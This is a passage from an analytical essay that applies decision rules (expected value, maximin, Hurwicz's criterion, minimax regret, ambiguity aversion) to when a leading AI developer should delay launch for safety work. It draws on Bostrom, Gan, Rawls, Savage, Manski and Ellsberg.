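Jones's planner cannot wait for AI to become safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Other expected-value models include that choice. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which waiting allows safety work to continue but exposes humanity to other dangers, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. Waiting is better as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the annual risk from those dangers. For example, if the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a tenth each year and the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, it is best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

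Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. He considers only people alive today, who can expect about 40 more years of life. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising that figure to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

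The model gives a less extreme answer when waiting is possible. With safety improving by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk falls to about 19%, against 1% in the calculation above. Almost all of the difference comes from the loss from waiting, which is 2.5% a year if one counts everyone who dies and 0.1% if one counts only human extinction. In most of the cases he tries, the best delay is a few years at most. Longer delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

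The averaging involves an implicit moral judgement. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill nine people in ten would raise average life expectancy, since a tenth of 1,400 years is more than 40. Many people would reject such a launch. Jones makes a similar point about his own planner, who treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse, but Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. He does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

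He also thinks the timing of a pause matters, because researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it.

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when to pause. In Gan's model, a month of delay is worthwhile if it removes more later danger than it adds by keeping the current AI running for another month. At the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress, it removes about 50 times as much danger as it adds. By the sixteenth month it adds more than it removes, because the current AI is already dangerous and little remains for new safety knowledge to protect. A one-year pause at the start that moves computing power from capability research to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.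 A pause in the ninth month does better only if safety research becomes three times as productive during the period and half of the earlier findings stop being useful. Even then, it lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%.

These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match them. The disagreement with Bostrom may also be smaller than it looks, because Gan's period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. By then, researchers might already have much of what Bostrom hopes to gain by waiting for the finished system.

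None of these models includes a rival that makes its own choices. Gan comes closest by limiting the leader's delay to 12 months behind its full-speed schedule, but that limit is fixed and known. Bostrom discusses a leader that uses up its lead on precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

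In the example, the risk starts at 40% and halves every 4 months. Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of about 20 months for a leader with no rival, by which time the risk is down to about 1%. That delay is more than twice the longest lead in the table, which is 9 months.

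## Maximin: choosing by the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities. A leader that follows it finds the worst payoff of each option over all the possible states, then picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. It chooses as if an enemy were going to set its lead after seeing its choice.

In the example, racing is worth 60 at every lead, while either delay is worth only 36 if the lead is 2 months. A leader using maximin therefore races. This result does not depend on the numbers in the table, though it may seem odd that such a cautious rule leads to an option with a 40% chance of catastrophe.

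### Why maximin races

Suppose the leader values its own safe win at *V*, a safe win by the rival at *W*, and a catastrophe at 0. Racing carries the same chance of catastrophe, *r*, whichever side races. Suppose also that the leader cannot rule out that its lead is shorter than even the shortest delay it could choose.

- Racing is worth (1 − *r*)*V* at every lead.
- At the shortest lead, the rival overtakes the leader during any delay, so the delay is worth (1 − *r*)*W*. Its worst case cannot be better than that.

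The worst case of racing is therefore better by at least (1 − *r*)(*V* − *W*). This is positive whenever the leader prefers its own win and catastrophe is not certain. A higher chance of catastrophe shrinks the difference but never reverses it. At a 90% chance, racing is worth 10 and being overtaken is worth 6, so maximin still favors racing. At 99%, the values are 1 and 0.6.

Being unsure of the danger doesn't change the choice either. If the leader thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 10% to 90%, every option's worst case is at 90%, and the comparison is again 10 against at most 6.

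### When maximin favours slowing

This result changes if the leader can rule out the shortest leads. Once it rules out a 2-month lead, the worst cases are 60 for racing, 80 for the 4-month delay and 36 for the 8-month delay, so a leader using maximin chooses the 4-month delay. If it can also rule out a 5-month lead, it chooses the 8-month delay. In general, it chooses the longest delay that fits within the shortest lead it considers possible. This is a strict version of Amodei's limit on slowing down.

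Maximin's choice depends as much on the available delays as on the possible leads. If the leader could also delay for 2 months, it would finish first even with a 2-month lead. That delay would be worth about 72 in every column, so maximin would favor it over racing. A 1-month delay would be worth about 66. Maximin therefore favors racing only if the leader cannot rule out a lead too short for any worthwhile delay. The theft of a finished model could leave the leader with such a lead. Evidence that this is unlikely would not change the maximin choice unless it ruled the possibility out.

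A much safer rival could also reverse the choice. With the example's values of 100 and 60, being overtaken is better than racing only if the rival's chance of avoiding catastrophe is more than one and two-thirds times the leader's. This cannot happen in the example, because the leader avoids catastrophe 60% of the time and even a rival that ran no risk would only produce a tie. If racing gave the leader an 80% chance of catastrophe, being overtaken would be better if the rival's chance of catastrophe were below about 67%. But the rival would have to become that much safer while racing to overtake.

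The rival might agree to slow too. If it delays for as long as the leader does, the lead stays the same and nobody overtakes. The 4-month delay is then worth 80 at every lead and the 8-month delay 90, so maximin picks the longer one. This holds only if the leader is certain that the rival will keep to the agreement. If the leader lists even one state in which the rival cheats and the lead is 2 months, the worst case of either delay falls back to 36. Inspections that would catch nine cheats out of ten would not change the choice, because maximin ignores how unlikely cheating is.

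### The worst case of what?

Racing is worth 60 only on average. It ends in either a safe win, worth 100, or a catastrophe, worth 0, and a leader could reasonably count the catastrophe as its worst case. If the leader scores final outcomes instead of averages, either delay can end in a safe win by the leader, a safe win by the rival or a catastrophe, so the worst case is 0 for all three options and maximin cannot choose between them.

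Averaging payoffs over the chance of catastrophe is defensible in the example, where that chance is known, because maximin is meant for uncertainty without known probabilities. But real leaders don't know that chance. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen option can vary markedly with which possible states are listed, even if the rule and the payoffs stay the same. Here the leader's choice depends on whether it treats the danger as a known risk or as another unknown.

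One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes. John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous outside statistics, favoured a similar method for comparing societies, which compares the second-worst-off people if the worst-off are equally badly off. If the leader lists each final outcome once, the second-worst outcome is 100 for racing and 60 for either delay, so the leader races.

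A more detailed list of states gives a different answer. Suppose there may be no danger, a danger that 4 months of work would remove, a danger that only 8 months would remove, or a danger that neither would remove. Combining these four cases with the three leads makes twelve states. Racing does worst, because it ends in catastrophe in nine of them and either delay does so in seven. The 4-month delay beats the 8-month delay because the rival wins safely in one state instead of two. So the leader's choice depends on how finely it divides the states, as it did with the principle of indifference.

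### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that counts the best case as well as the worst. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The leader chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case:

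score = *w* × worst payoff + (1 − *w*) × best payoff.

A weight of 1 gives maximin. A weight of 0 gives the opposite rule, maximax, which looks only at the best case.

| Option | Worst case | Best case | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay 4 months | 36 | 80 | 58 | 53.6 |
| Delay 8 months | 36 | 90 | 63 | 57.6 |

The 8-month delay scores highest when the weight on the worst case is below about 0.56, and racing scores highest above that. Near this threshold, a slight increase in pessimism moves the leader straight from the longest delay to none. The weight reflects the leader's attitude, so evidence about the lead can't show that 0.5 is more correct than 0.6.

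No weight makes the 4-month delay the best option, because it has the same worst case as the 8-month delay and a lower best case. It does better than the 8-month delay only at a lead of 5 months, and Hurwicz's rule does not use that column.

Hurwicz had an argument for ignoring the middle cases. He later improved it with Kenneth Arrow, and the final version is Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, which first appeared in 1972. In the simplified form that *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives, it rests on four conditions:

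- The leader's preferences do not run in a circle.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
- It does not matter which states carry which payoffs, only what the payoffs are.
- Merging two states makes no difference if each option pays the same in both.

Suppose there are only two states. Option A gives 36 in the first and 80 in the second, and option B gives 80 and then 36. By the third condition they are equally good. Dividing the second state into two gives A payoffs of 36, 80 and 80, and B payoffs of 80, 36 and 36. By the fourth condition they are still equally good. A now has the same payoffs as the 4-month delay. Rearranged, B's payoffs are 36, 36 and 80, the same as the 8-month delay's except that the delay's best case is 90. The 8-month delay must therefore be at least as good as the 4-month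 one. The same reasoning shows that any two options with the same best and worst cases are equally good, whatever lies between.

The fourth condition is attractive because it prevents a problem with the principle of indifference, under which dividing one state into two can change the choice. But it also makes the number of states in which an option does well irrelevant. The leader knows, without any probabilities, that the 4-month delay succeeds at every lead where the 8-month delay does, and also at a 5-month lead, but Hurwicz's rule does not use this information.

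The conditions also conflict with the usual test for dominated options. An option with payoffs of 36, 80 and 80 dominates one with payoffs of 36, 36 and 80, yet they rank equally under the theorem. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* says that the conditions "sail very close to inconsistency" for this reason, and mentions that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has presented much the same result as a proof that no rule can meet every plausible condition. A leader can discard dominated options before applying the rule, but the rule will still ignore the middle cases of those that remain. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) had already begun to compare rules by the conditions they satisfy.

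### Rawls's conditions

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every decision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they should use maximin, and so prefer principles that guarantee everyone basic liberties over ones that maximise average welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists his three conditions for using the rule. The chooser must have no secure basis for estimating probabilities. The option maximin picks must guarantee a minimum that the chooser can live with, so that gains above it matter relatively little. The other options must have worst outcomes that the chooser could not accept. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to work out when precaution is justified.

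The leader roughly meets the first condition because its evidence about the lead does not support firm probabilities. Rawls later said this condition plays only a minor role and the other two are crucial.

The second condition is doubtful. Racing guarantees the leader an average of 60, but that average includes a 40% chance of catastrophe in the example, whereas Rawls's guaranteed minimum was supposed to hold even for the person who ended up worst off. The possible gains from delaying do not seem minor either, since a successful 4-month delay would halve the chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 5% would have a better case for calling the minimum acceptable, although that is still a lot of risk to accept when the disaster is irreversible.

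Whether the leader meets the third condition depends on how it values a rival's win. A leader that thinks a safe win by an authoritarian rival would be as bad as a catastrophe cannot accept the worst outcome of a delay. A leader that values that win at 60 would be disappointed but could accept it. Racing can also end in catastrophe, so the condition gives neither leader a reason to prefer it. Rawls's argument works because one of the options avoids the intolerable outcomes. None of the leader's three options does that, though a long joint slowdown would come closer.

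### Harsanyi's objection

Savage criticised maximin in 1951 for its pessimism. The economist John Harsanyi attacked Rawls's use of it more broadly in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions, and that people choosing behind Rawls's veil should maximise expected utility instead. Since they know nothing about their future positions, he thought they should treat every position as equally likely.

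Rawls himself supplied a standard example. One lottery pays either 0 or *n*, and another pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst payoff is higher. If *n* is 100, this means giving up a possible 100 to raise the worst payoff from 0 to a hundredth.

The AI leader can face a similar choice. Suppose racing carries a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 4-month delay halves that chance. Racing is worth 10 points, delaying without being overtaken is worth 55, and delaying and being overtaken is worth 6. A leader following maximin would race, giving up a possible gain of 45 points to avoid a possible loss of 4. It would do so even if it were 99.9% sure that its lead was long enough for the delay, whereas a leader following the expected-value rule would delay if it were more than about 8% sure.

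The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Harsanyi that a rule can be wrong for most choices and still be right for a few. If you need a payoff of 1/*n* to save your life, you should take the lottery that guarantees it. The people in Rawls's original position choose once, with no chance to renegotiate, and everything they care about depends on the result. They can refuse to gamble without being unusually afraid of risk, just as people who enjoy gambling still insure their homes.

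An AI leader's choice may also be irreversible and impossible to repeat, but the reply gives little support to racing. Insurance and the life-saving lottery are sensible because they secure what matters most, but racing does not secure survival. If survival were all that mattered, the leader would value a rival's safe win as highly as its own, and the 4-month delay in the example would dominate racing.

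Harsanyi's alternative also relies on the principle of indifference, because it treats every position as equally likely, so for an AI leader the result depends on how it divides up the possible leads. Harsanyi also gave his assumption a moral reading, as a way of giving everyone's interests equal weight. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, goes further and argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory. Rawls wanted to model autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. If that is right, neither man's case for his rule carries over directly to a company or government guessing at the size of its lead. The objection that maximin ignores likely and very large gains still applies to the leader, because it does not depend on a view of justice.

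The leader can also give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the others. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that maximising the total is only one of many possible rules. Suppose the leader facing a 90% chance of catastrophe counts a loss from being overtaken five times as heavily as a gain of the same size. It would delay for 4 months if it were more than about 31% sure of its lead. A leader that knows something about the probabilities, but not enough to settle on one prior, can judge each option by the worst case among several priors, which is how economists usually model ambiguity aversion.

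## Minimax regret: limiting the cost of a misjudged lead

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of a book by Wald, criticized maximin and proposed judging options by their regret instead. An option's regret in a given state is the payoff of the best available option in that state minus the option's own payoff, measured in points. A leader that follows the minimax-regret rule finds each option's largest regret over the possible states, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

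### The regret table

In the example, the best available payoffs at leads of 2, 5 and 9 months are 60, 80 and 90. Racing gives the best payoff at a 2-month lead, so its regret there is 0, and either delay has a regret of 60 − 36 = 24.

| Option | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 9 months | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Delay 4 months | 24 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
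| Delay 8 months | 24 | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The 4-month delay has the smallest largest regret, so the leader chooses it.

This result accounts for both ways of misjudging the lead. A leader that slows with a 2-month lead loses 24 points, because the rival wins a race the leader could have won. A leader that races with a 9-month lead loses 30, because it had time for 8 months of safety work and did none. Maximin does not count the second mistake, because racing's worst payoff is the same whether or not the leader could have done much better. The 8-month delay does badly on regret because a leader with a 5-month lead is overtaken when it could have delayed safely for 4 months.

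Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, the choice also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a chance of catastrophe *r* and the rest of the example stays the same, the largest regret of racing is 75*r*. The largest regret of the 4-month delay is 40(1 − *r*), or 25*r* once *r* is above about 62%. The leader therefore delays for 4 months if *r* is more than about 35%, and races otherwise. It would delay if it accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75%, and race if it accepted the forecasters' 25% or the 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. With *r* at 40%, it delays only if it values a safe win by the rival at more than 50.

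Minimax regret also avoids the most serious part of Harsanyi's objection. If racing carries a 90% chance of catastrophe and the leader can only race or delay for 4 months, the largest regret is 45 for racing and 4 for delaying. The leader therefore delays, whereas under maximin it would race.

### Regret and pessimism

Minimax regret and maximin both judge options by their worst cases, which makes them easy to confuse. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes do confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. For example, they agree if the best available payoff is the same in every state, since regret is then a fixed number minus the payoff.

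Savage (1972), the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), illustrates the difference with an example from Hodges and Lehmann. Someone watches many tosses of a coin that may be biased, then states a probability that the next toss will be heads. They pay a fine equal to the square of the difference between that probability and 1 if the toss is heads, and the square of the probability if it is tails. Someone using maximin says one half, even after a thousand heads in a row, because a fair coin is the hardest to predict, with an expected fine of at least a quarter, and any other answer does worse if the coin is fair.

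But much of the fine comes from chance, and no prediction could avoid that part. Regret leaves it out and is only the square of the error in the stated probability, and someone who minimises the largest regret does learn from the tosses. For the leader, a short lead is like the fair coin, because even the best option is worth only 60 at a 2-month lead, and maximin compares the options only at that lead.

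The option with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected value, because the best payoff in each state does not depend on what the leader chooses. If the states are equally likely, the 4-month delay has an expected regret of 11.3, which is also the value of perfect information. Minimax regret can lead to a different choice only because it uses each option's largest regret and ignores how likely each state is. A leader following it would delay for 4 months even if it were 99% sure that its lead was 2 months.

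Savage thought this was a real weakness. One of his examples is estimating a coin's chance of heads from a very large number of tosses. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax-regret estimate is better than the ordinary one, the share of heads observed, by less than 1% if the true chance is within about 0.04 of one half. Outside that range the ordinary estimate is better, often by much more. Few people are sure enough that a coin is nearly fair to want the minimax-regret estimate, so Savage concluded that the rule was "at best a rule of thumb."

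### How the list of options changes the choice

Suppose the leader learns that an 8-month delay is impractical. It was not going to choose that delay, and the payoffs of the other two options stay the same. But the best payoff at a 9-month lead falls from 90 to 80, so the regret of racing at that lead falls from 30 to 20. The largest regret is now 20 for racing and 24 for the 4-month delay, so the leader races.

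If the leader compares the options two at a time, its choices run in a circle:

- It races rather than delay for 4 months, because the largest regrets are 20 and 24.
- It delays for 4 months rather than 8, because they are 10 and 44.
- It delays for 8 months rather than race, because they are 24 and 30.

When the only options are racing and a single delay, minimax regret amounts to assuming a 50% chance that the leader's lead is long enough. The 4-month delay is worthwhile only if that chance is at least about 55%, and the 8-month delay only if it is at least 44%, so the rule favors only the 8-month delay over racing.

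The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Savage compares the leader to a customer who was going to buy chicken or ham, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. This customer violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth option, worth 100 if the lead is 2 months and nothing otherwise. The largest regret is now 40 for racing, 64 for either delay and 90 for the new option, so adding the option makes the leader race, even though the leader doesn't choose the new option itself. As long as no payoff exceeds 100, as in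 this example, no added option can make the leader choose the 8-month delay, because that delay's largest regret is always at least 44 and racing's is never more than 40.

Minimax regret resists one kind of manipulation, the decoy, which is an inferior product that shops sometimes add to make another look like a good buy. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that adding a dominated option can never change a minimax-regret choice. For example, a 12-month delay is worth 36 at all three leads, and adding it to the table has no effect. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states more generally that if a new option is not strictly best in any state, the leader either keeps its choice or switches to the new option.

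A leader can therefore protect itself by including the best option for every state before it calculates any regrets. In the example, it would consider every length of delay and every length of lead. For any given delay, regret is greatest when the lead is either just too short for it or very long. A delay worth 68 when it succeeds has a regret of 68 − 36 = 32 in the first case and close to 100 − 68 = 32 in the second. Any other delay has a larger regret in one of the two cases. A delay of about 1.3 months is worth 68, so the leader chooses that instead of the 4 months it chose from three options.

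If the shortest lead the leader considers possible is longer than 1.3 months, it delays for exactly the length of that shortest lead, as it would under maximin. If the lead might be shorter than 1.3 months, a leader using maximin avoids any delay that might be too long, while one using minimax regret accepts some danger of being overtaken to do a little safety work.

### The case for the rule

Savage accepted Chernoff's example but thought it less damaging than it looked. Nobody he knew claimed that minimax regret identifies the best option. People use it when they cannot say what "best" means because they have no probabilities, or only vague ones. By his theorem, a rule that doesn't use probabilities must either fail to rank options consistently or violate the sure-thing principle. Maximin ranks options consistently but violates the principle.

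He also read the rule in another way that makes the effect of the list quite natural. Each column of the table can stand for a person's opinion instead of a possible state. The group then chooses the option that minimizes the largest loss any member expects. A banquet committee about to order chicken might hear that goose is available and compromise on duck. A government choosing how far to slow could be in the same position if one adviser is convinced that the lead is 2 months, another 5 and a third 9. The third adviser objects strongly to racing if an 8-month delay is possible, and the group compromises on a 4-month delay. Without the 8-month option, that objection weakens and the group races.

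Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that the game theorist Ken Binmore shares Chernoff's view, but replies that obeying the independence condition is not a virtue in itself. It is hard to say what the leader loses by breaking it. If a single option has the smallest maximum regret, no other option can dominate it, so a leader who follows the rule will not choose an option that is plainly worse than another. The more practical concern is that the list of options may be arbitrary, or that somebody may have drawn it up to influence the result.

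Manski's argument for minimax regret starts from problems that more data of the same kind cannot settle. Researchers can always reach a precise answer by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less believable, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He therefore prefers weak assumptions that narrow the unknown to a range. A leader can probably put its lead within a range this way, and minimax regret needs only the range. Dominitz and Manski like that an option's largest regret measures how far it can fall short of the best one, whatever the truth turns out to be. They don't claim that the rule is more intelligent than expected value or maximin.

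Regret is also useful for judging evidence. When a decision-maker acts on a test result, the regret in each state is the probability that the test leads to the wrong choice, multiplied by the size of the resulting loss. Conventional statistical tests do not account for the size of the loss. Researchers usually keep one kind of error to 5% and accept whatever rate of the other kind follows. In medical trials, Manski and Tetenov found that choosing the treatment with the better average result always came much closer to the best possible choice than common tests did.

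A leader that demands near-proof of a long lead before slowing down makes a similar mistake. Suppose its only options are to race or to delay for 4 months. A strict test wrongly reports a long lead 5% of the time but misses a truly long lead 60% of the time. Its regrets are 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 if the lead is short and 0.6 × 20 = 12 if it is long. A test that is wrong 20% of the time either way has regrets of 4.8 and 4, so the less strict test is better because its largest regret is 4.8 rather than 12. The error rates are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever the two mistakes are about equally bad.

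### Gan's division of computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to AI policy, though the unknown is how well safety research works rather than the size of the lead. The model takes its 18-month period and 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from Gan's paper on risk ceilings and deadlines. A company starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can change these shares within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received in those 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

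The regulator has to fix one set of shares before learning how safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which he calls technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. In three of them, safety work also speeds up capability research. For each technology, Gan finds the lowest chance of catastrophe that a regulator could reach with fixed shares if they knew that technology was the real one. Regret is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is under the shares the regulator chose.

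The best compromise depends partly on whether customers can use the computing power that capability research frees when the 18 months end. If they can use all of it, the regulator keeps capability research at 50% and raises safety research to 14.5%, taking the extra computing power from customers. The results for five of the 13 technologies are below.

| Technology | Chance of catastrophe at the starting shares | Chance under the chosen shares | Regret (points) |
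|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Danger continues at full strength afterwards | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities and grows with total computing power | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten technologies where safety work does not speed up capabilities, the regret is zero. If customers cannot use the freed computing power, the regulator chooses different shares, and the regret in those ten is still at most 0.15 points. So uncertainty about the productivity of safety research matters little to the choice of shares. The worst regret, 5.9 points, arises when safety work does speed up capability research. Customers then lose less from the same shares, and a regulator who knew this could choose more safety research. Learning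 whether this side effect exists would remove the worst regret, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points.

The table also shows that a choice can have no regret and still be very dangerous. When danger continues afterwards, the chosen shares have a 99.3% chance of catastrophe but no regret, because no other fixed shares would do better. Gan also warns that differences between probabilities shrink as the probabilities approach 100%, so another measure of regret might rank the shares differently.

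The results also depend on which options are compared. Gan compares each choice only with other fixed shares. With the baseline technology, putting most of the extra safety research early in the period would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 51%. Compared with that option, the chosen shares have a regret of about 7 points, more than the worst regret in the exercise.

As in Gan's other paper, the lead enters the model only as a fixed, known limit of 12 months. This limit never rules out any shares the regulator could otherwise choose, because the limit on lost service is always stricter. In the main case, the chosen shares delay capabilities by about a month at most, which even a 2-month lead would allow. So Gan's regrets measure the loss from misjudging safety research, not from misjudging the lead. But the model suggests an option that the worked example lacks. A leader that can take computing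 power from its customers can reduce the danger without slowing down.

### A comparison with climate policy

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) apply minimax regret to climate policy, a better-studied problem, in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined published projections of growth, climate models, and estimates of the costs of warming and of cutting emissions into 100 different models. For each model they calculated the best path for cutting emissions, then tested every path in every model. The path whose largest regret was smallest reaches net-zero emissions by 2050. The path that maximises expected value, with every model given equal probability, reaches it nearly thirty years later.

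The difference arises because a path that emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than would have been best has about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the largest regret, of a path that emits 500 billion tonnes too little. In the AI example, the two mistakes lead to nearly the same regret, 30 points for racing with a long lead and 24 for slowing with a short one. Minimax regret therefore favours caution on climate because of the consequences of the mistakes there, which gives no general reason to expect it to favour caution in an AI race.

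The study's thirty-year gap may not come only from regret aversion, because the path with the lowest average regret also reaches zero by 2050. If both averages use equal weights and the same units, as they do in the AI example, the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average payoff. The way the study converts welfare into regret may therefore explain part of the gap.

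Chernoff's objection applies less to the climate study than to Gan's exercise, because the study's list already includes the best path for each of the 100 models. A new path might itself be chosen, but adding it could not change the choice among the existing paths. Like the AI leader in the example, the policymakers in the study choose once and do not adjust as they learn.

No published work appears to apply minimax regret to the size of an AI lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is fairly close in subject. It models a frontrunner and a laggard that can race or agree to a pause, but its main uncertainty is whether superintelligence is possible at all. Gan's model could be a starting point if its fixed 12-month limit were replaced with several possible leads. Under the main limit on lost service, this would change little because the delays are so short. If that limit is much looser and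 customers cannot use the freed computing power, the regulator's chosen delay rises to about five months, long enough for a misjudged lead to matter.

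## Ambiguity aversion: when the probabilities themselves are doubtful

The expected-value rule needs a single prior, while maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities. Many leaders would have some idea of the probabilities, but not enough to settle on a single prior. A leader might think a 2-month lead less likely than not, but have no idea whether its chance is nearer 10% or 40%. Daniel Ellsberg studied how people choose in this position.

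### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described two thought experiments. In one, a person can win $100 by drawing a ball of a particular colour from one of two urns. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they prefer to draw from the known urn whether they must bet on red or on black.

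No single prior fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%. The same preference when betting on black means they must think the chance of black is below 50% too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

The preference is strong enough that many people still choose the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls would win. After seeing one red and one black ball drawn from the unknown urn, people will pay somewhat more for a bet on it, but still much less than for a bet on the known urn.

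The other experiment uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests they think red more likely. But the same people prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, which suggests they think black more likely. This pair of preferences violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black pay the same if the ball is yellow, so raising that payment from $0 to $100 in both bets should not change which bet a person prefers.

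The rules without probabilities do not explain the pattern either. Every bet has a worst result of $0 and a best result of $100, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule give a tie within each pair. Minimax regret also gives a tie.

Ellsberg did not claim that everyone chooses this way. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, decided to keep breaking them. Savage himself was one of these people when Ellsberg last tested him.

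### Ambiguity and risk

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for doubt about the probabilities themselves, which is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100, even though the odds are clear, whereas an ambiguity-averse person prefers clear odds to unclear ones for the same prize. Risk aversion cannot explain the urn choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

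Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion push the leader in opposite directions. A more risk-averse leader would value the middle outcome, a safe win by the rival, closer to its own safe win. If it valued that outcome at 80 instead of 60, it would delay for 4 months when it was more than 37.5% sure of its lead, rather than about 55%. Ambiguity aversion favours racing in the example, because racing is worth 60 at every lead, while the value of a delay depends on a doubtful probability. Real racing is ambiguous too, since nobody knows how dangerous it is.

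### Choosing with a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) turned this aversion into a rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper they later published in 1989. A person with too little information to settle on one prior keeps a set of them, finds each option's lowest expected value across the set, and chooses the option for which that value is highest.

Suppose the leader thinks the chance *p* of a 2-month lead is between 10% and 40%, and splits the remaining probability equally between leads of 5 and 9 months. The 4-month delay is then worth 80 − 44*p* and the 8-month delay 63 − 27*p*.

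| Option | *p* = 10% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay 4 months | 75.6 | 62.4 | 58 |
| Delay 8 months | 60.3 | 52.2 | 49.5 |

Both delays do worst when a short lead is most likely, so the leader compares the options at the upper limit, a 40% chance of a short lead. It delays for 4 months, which scores 62.4, while racing scores 60. If the upper limit were 50%, the delay would score 58 and the leader would race. The leader switches to racing when the upper limit passes about 45%.

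The lower limit has no effect. Evidence that the chance of a short lead might be as low as 1% would not change the choice, but evidence that it can't be above 40% might. But the rule doesn't determine where the limits should be, so a leader that could not defend a single prior may also struggle to defend an upper limit of 40% rather than 50%.

Expected value and maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is the same as expected value. If it contains every possible prior, one of them makes the 2-month lead certain, so either delay scores 36 and the leader races, as under maximin.

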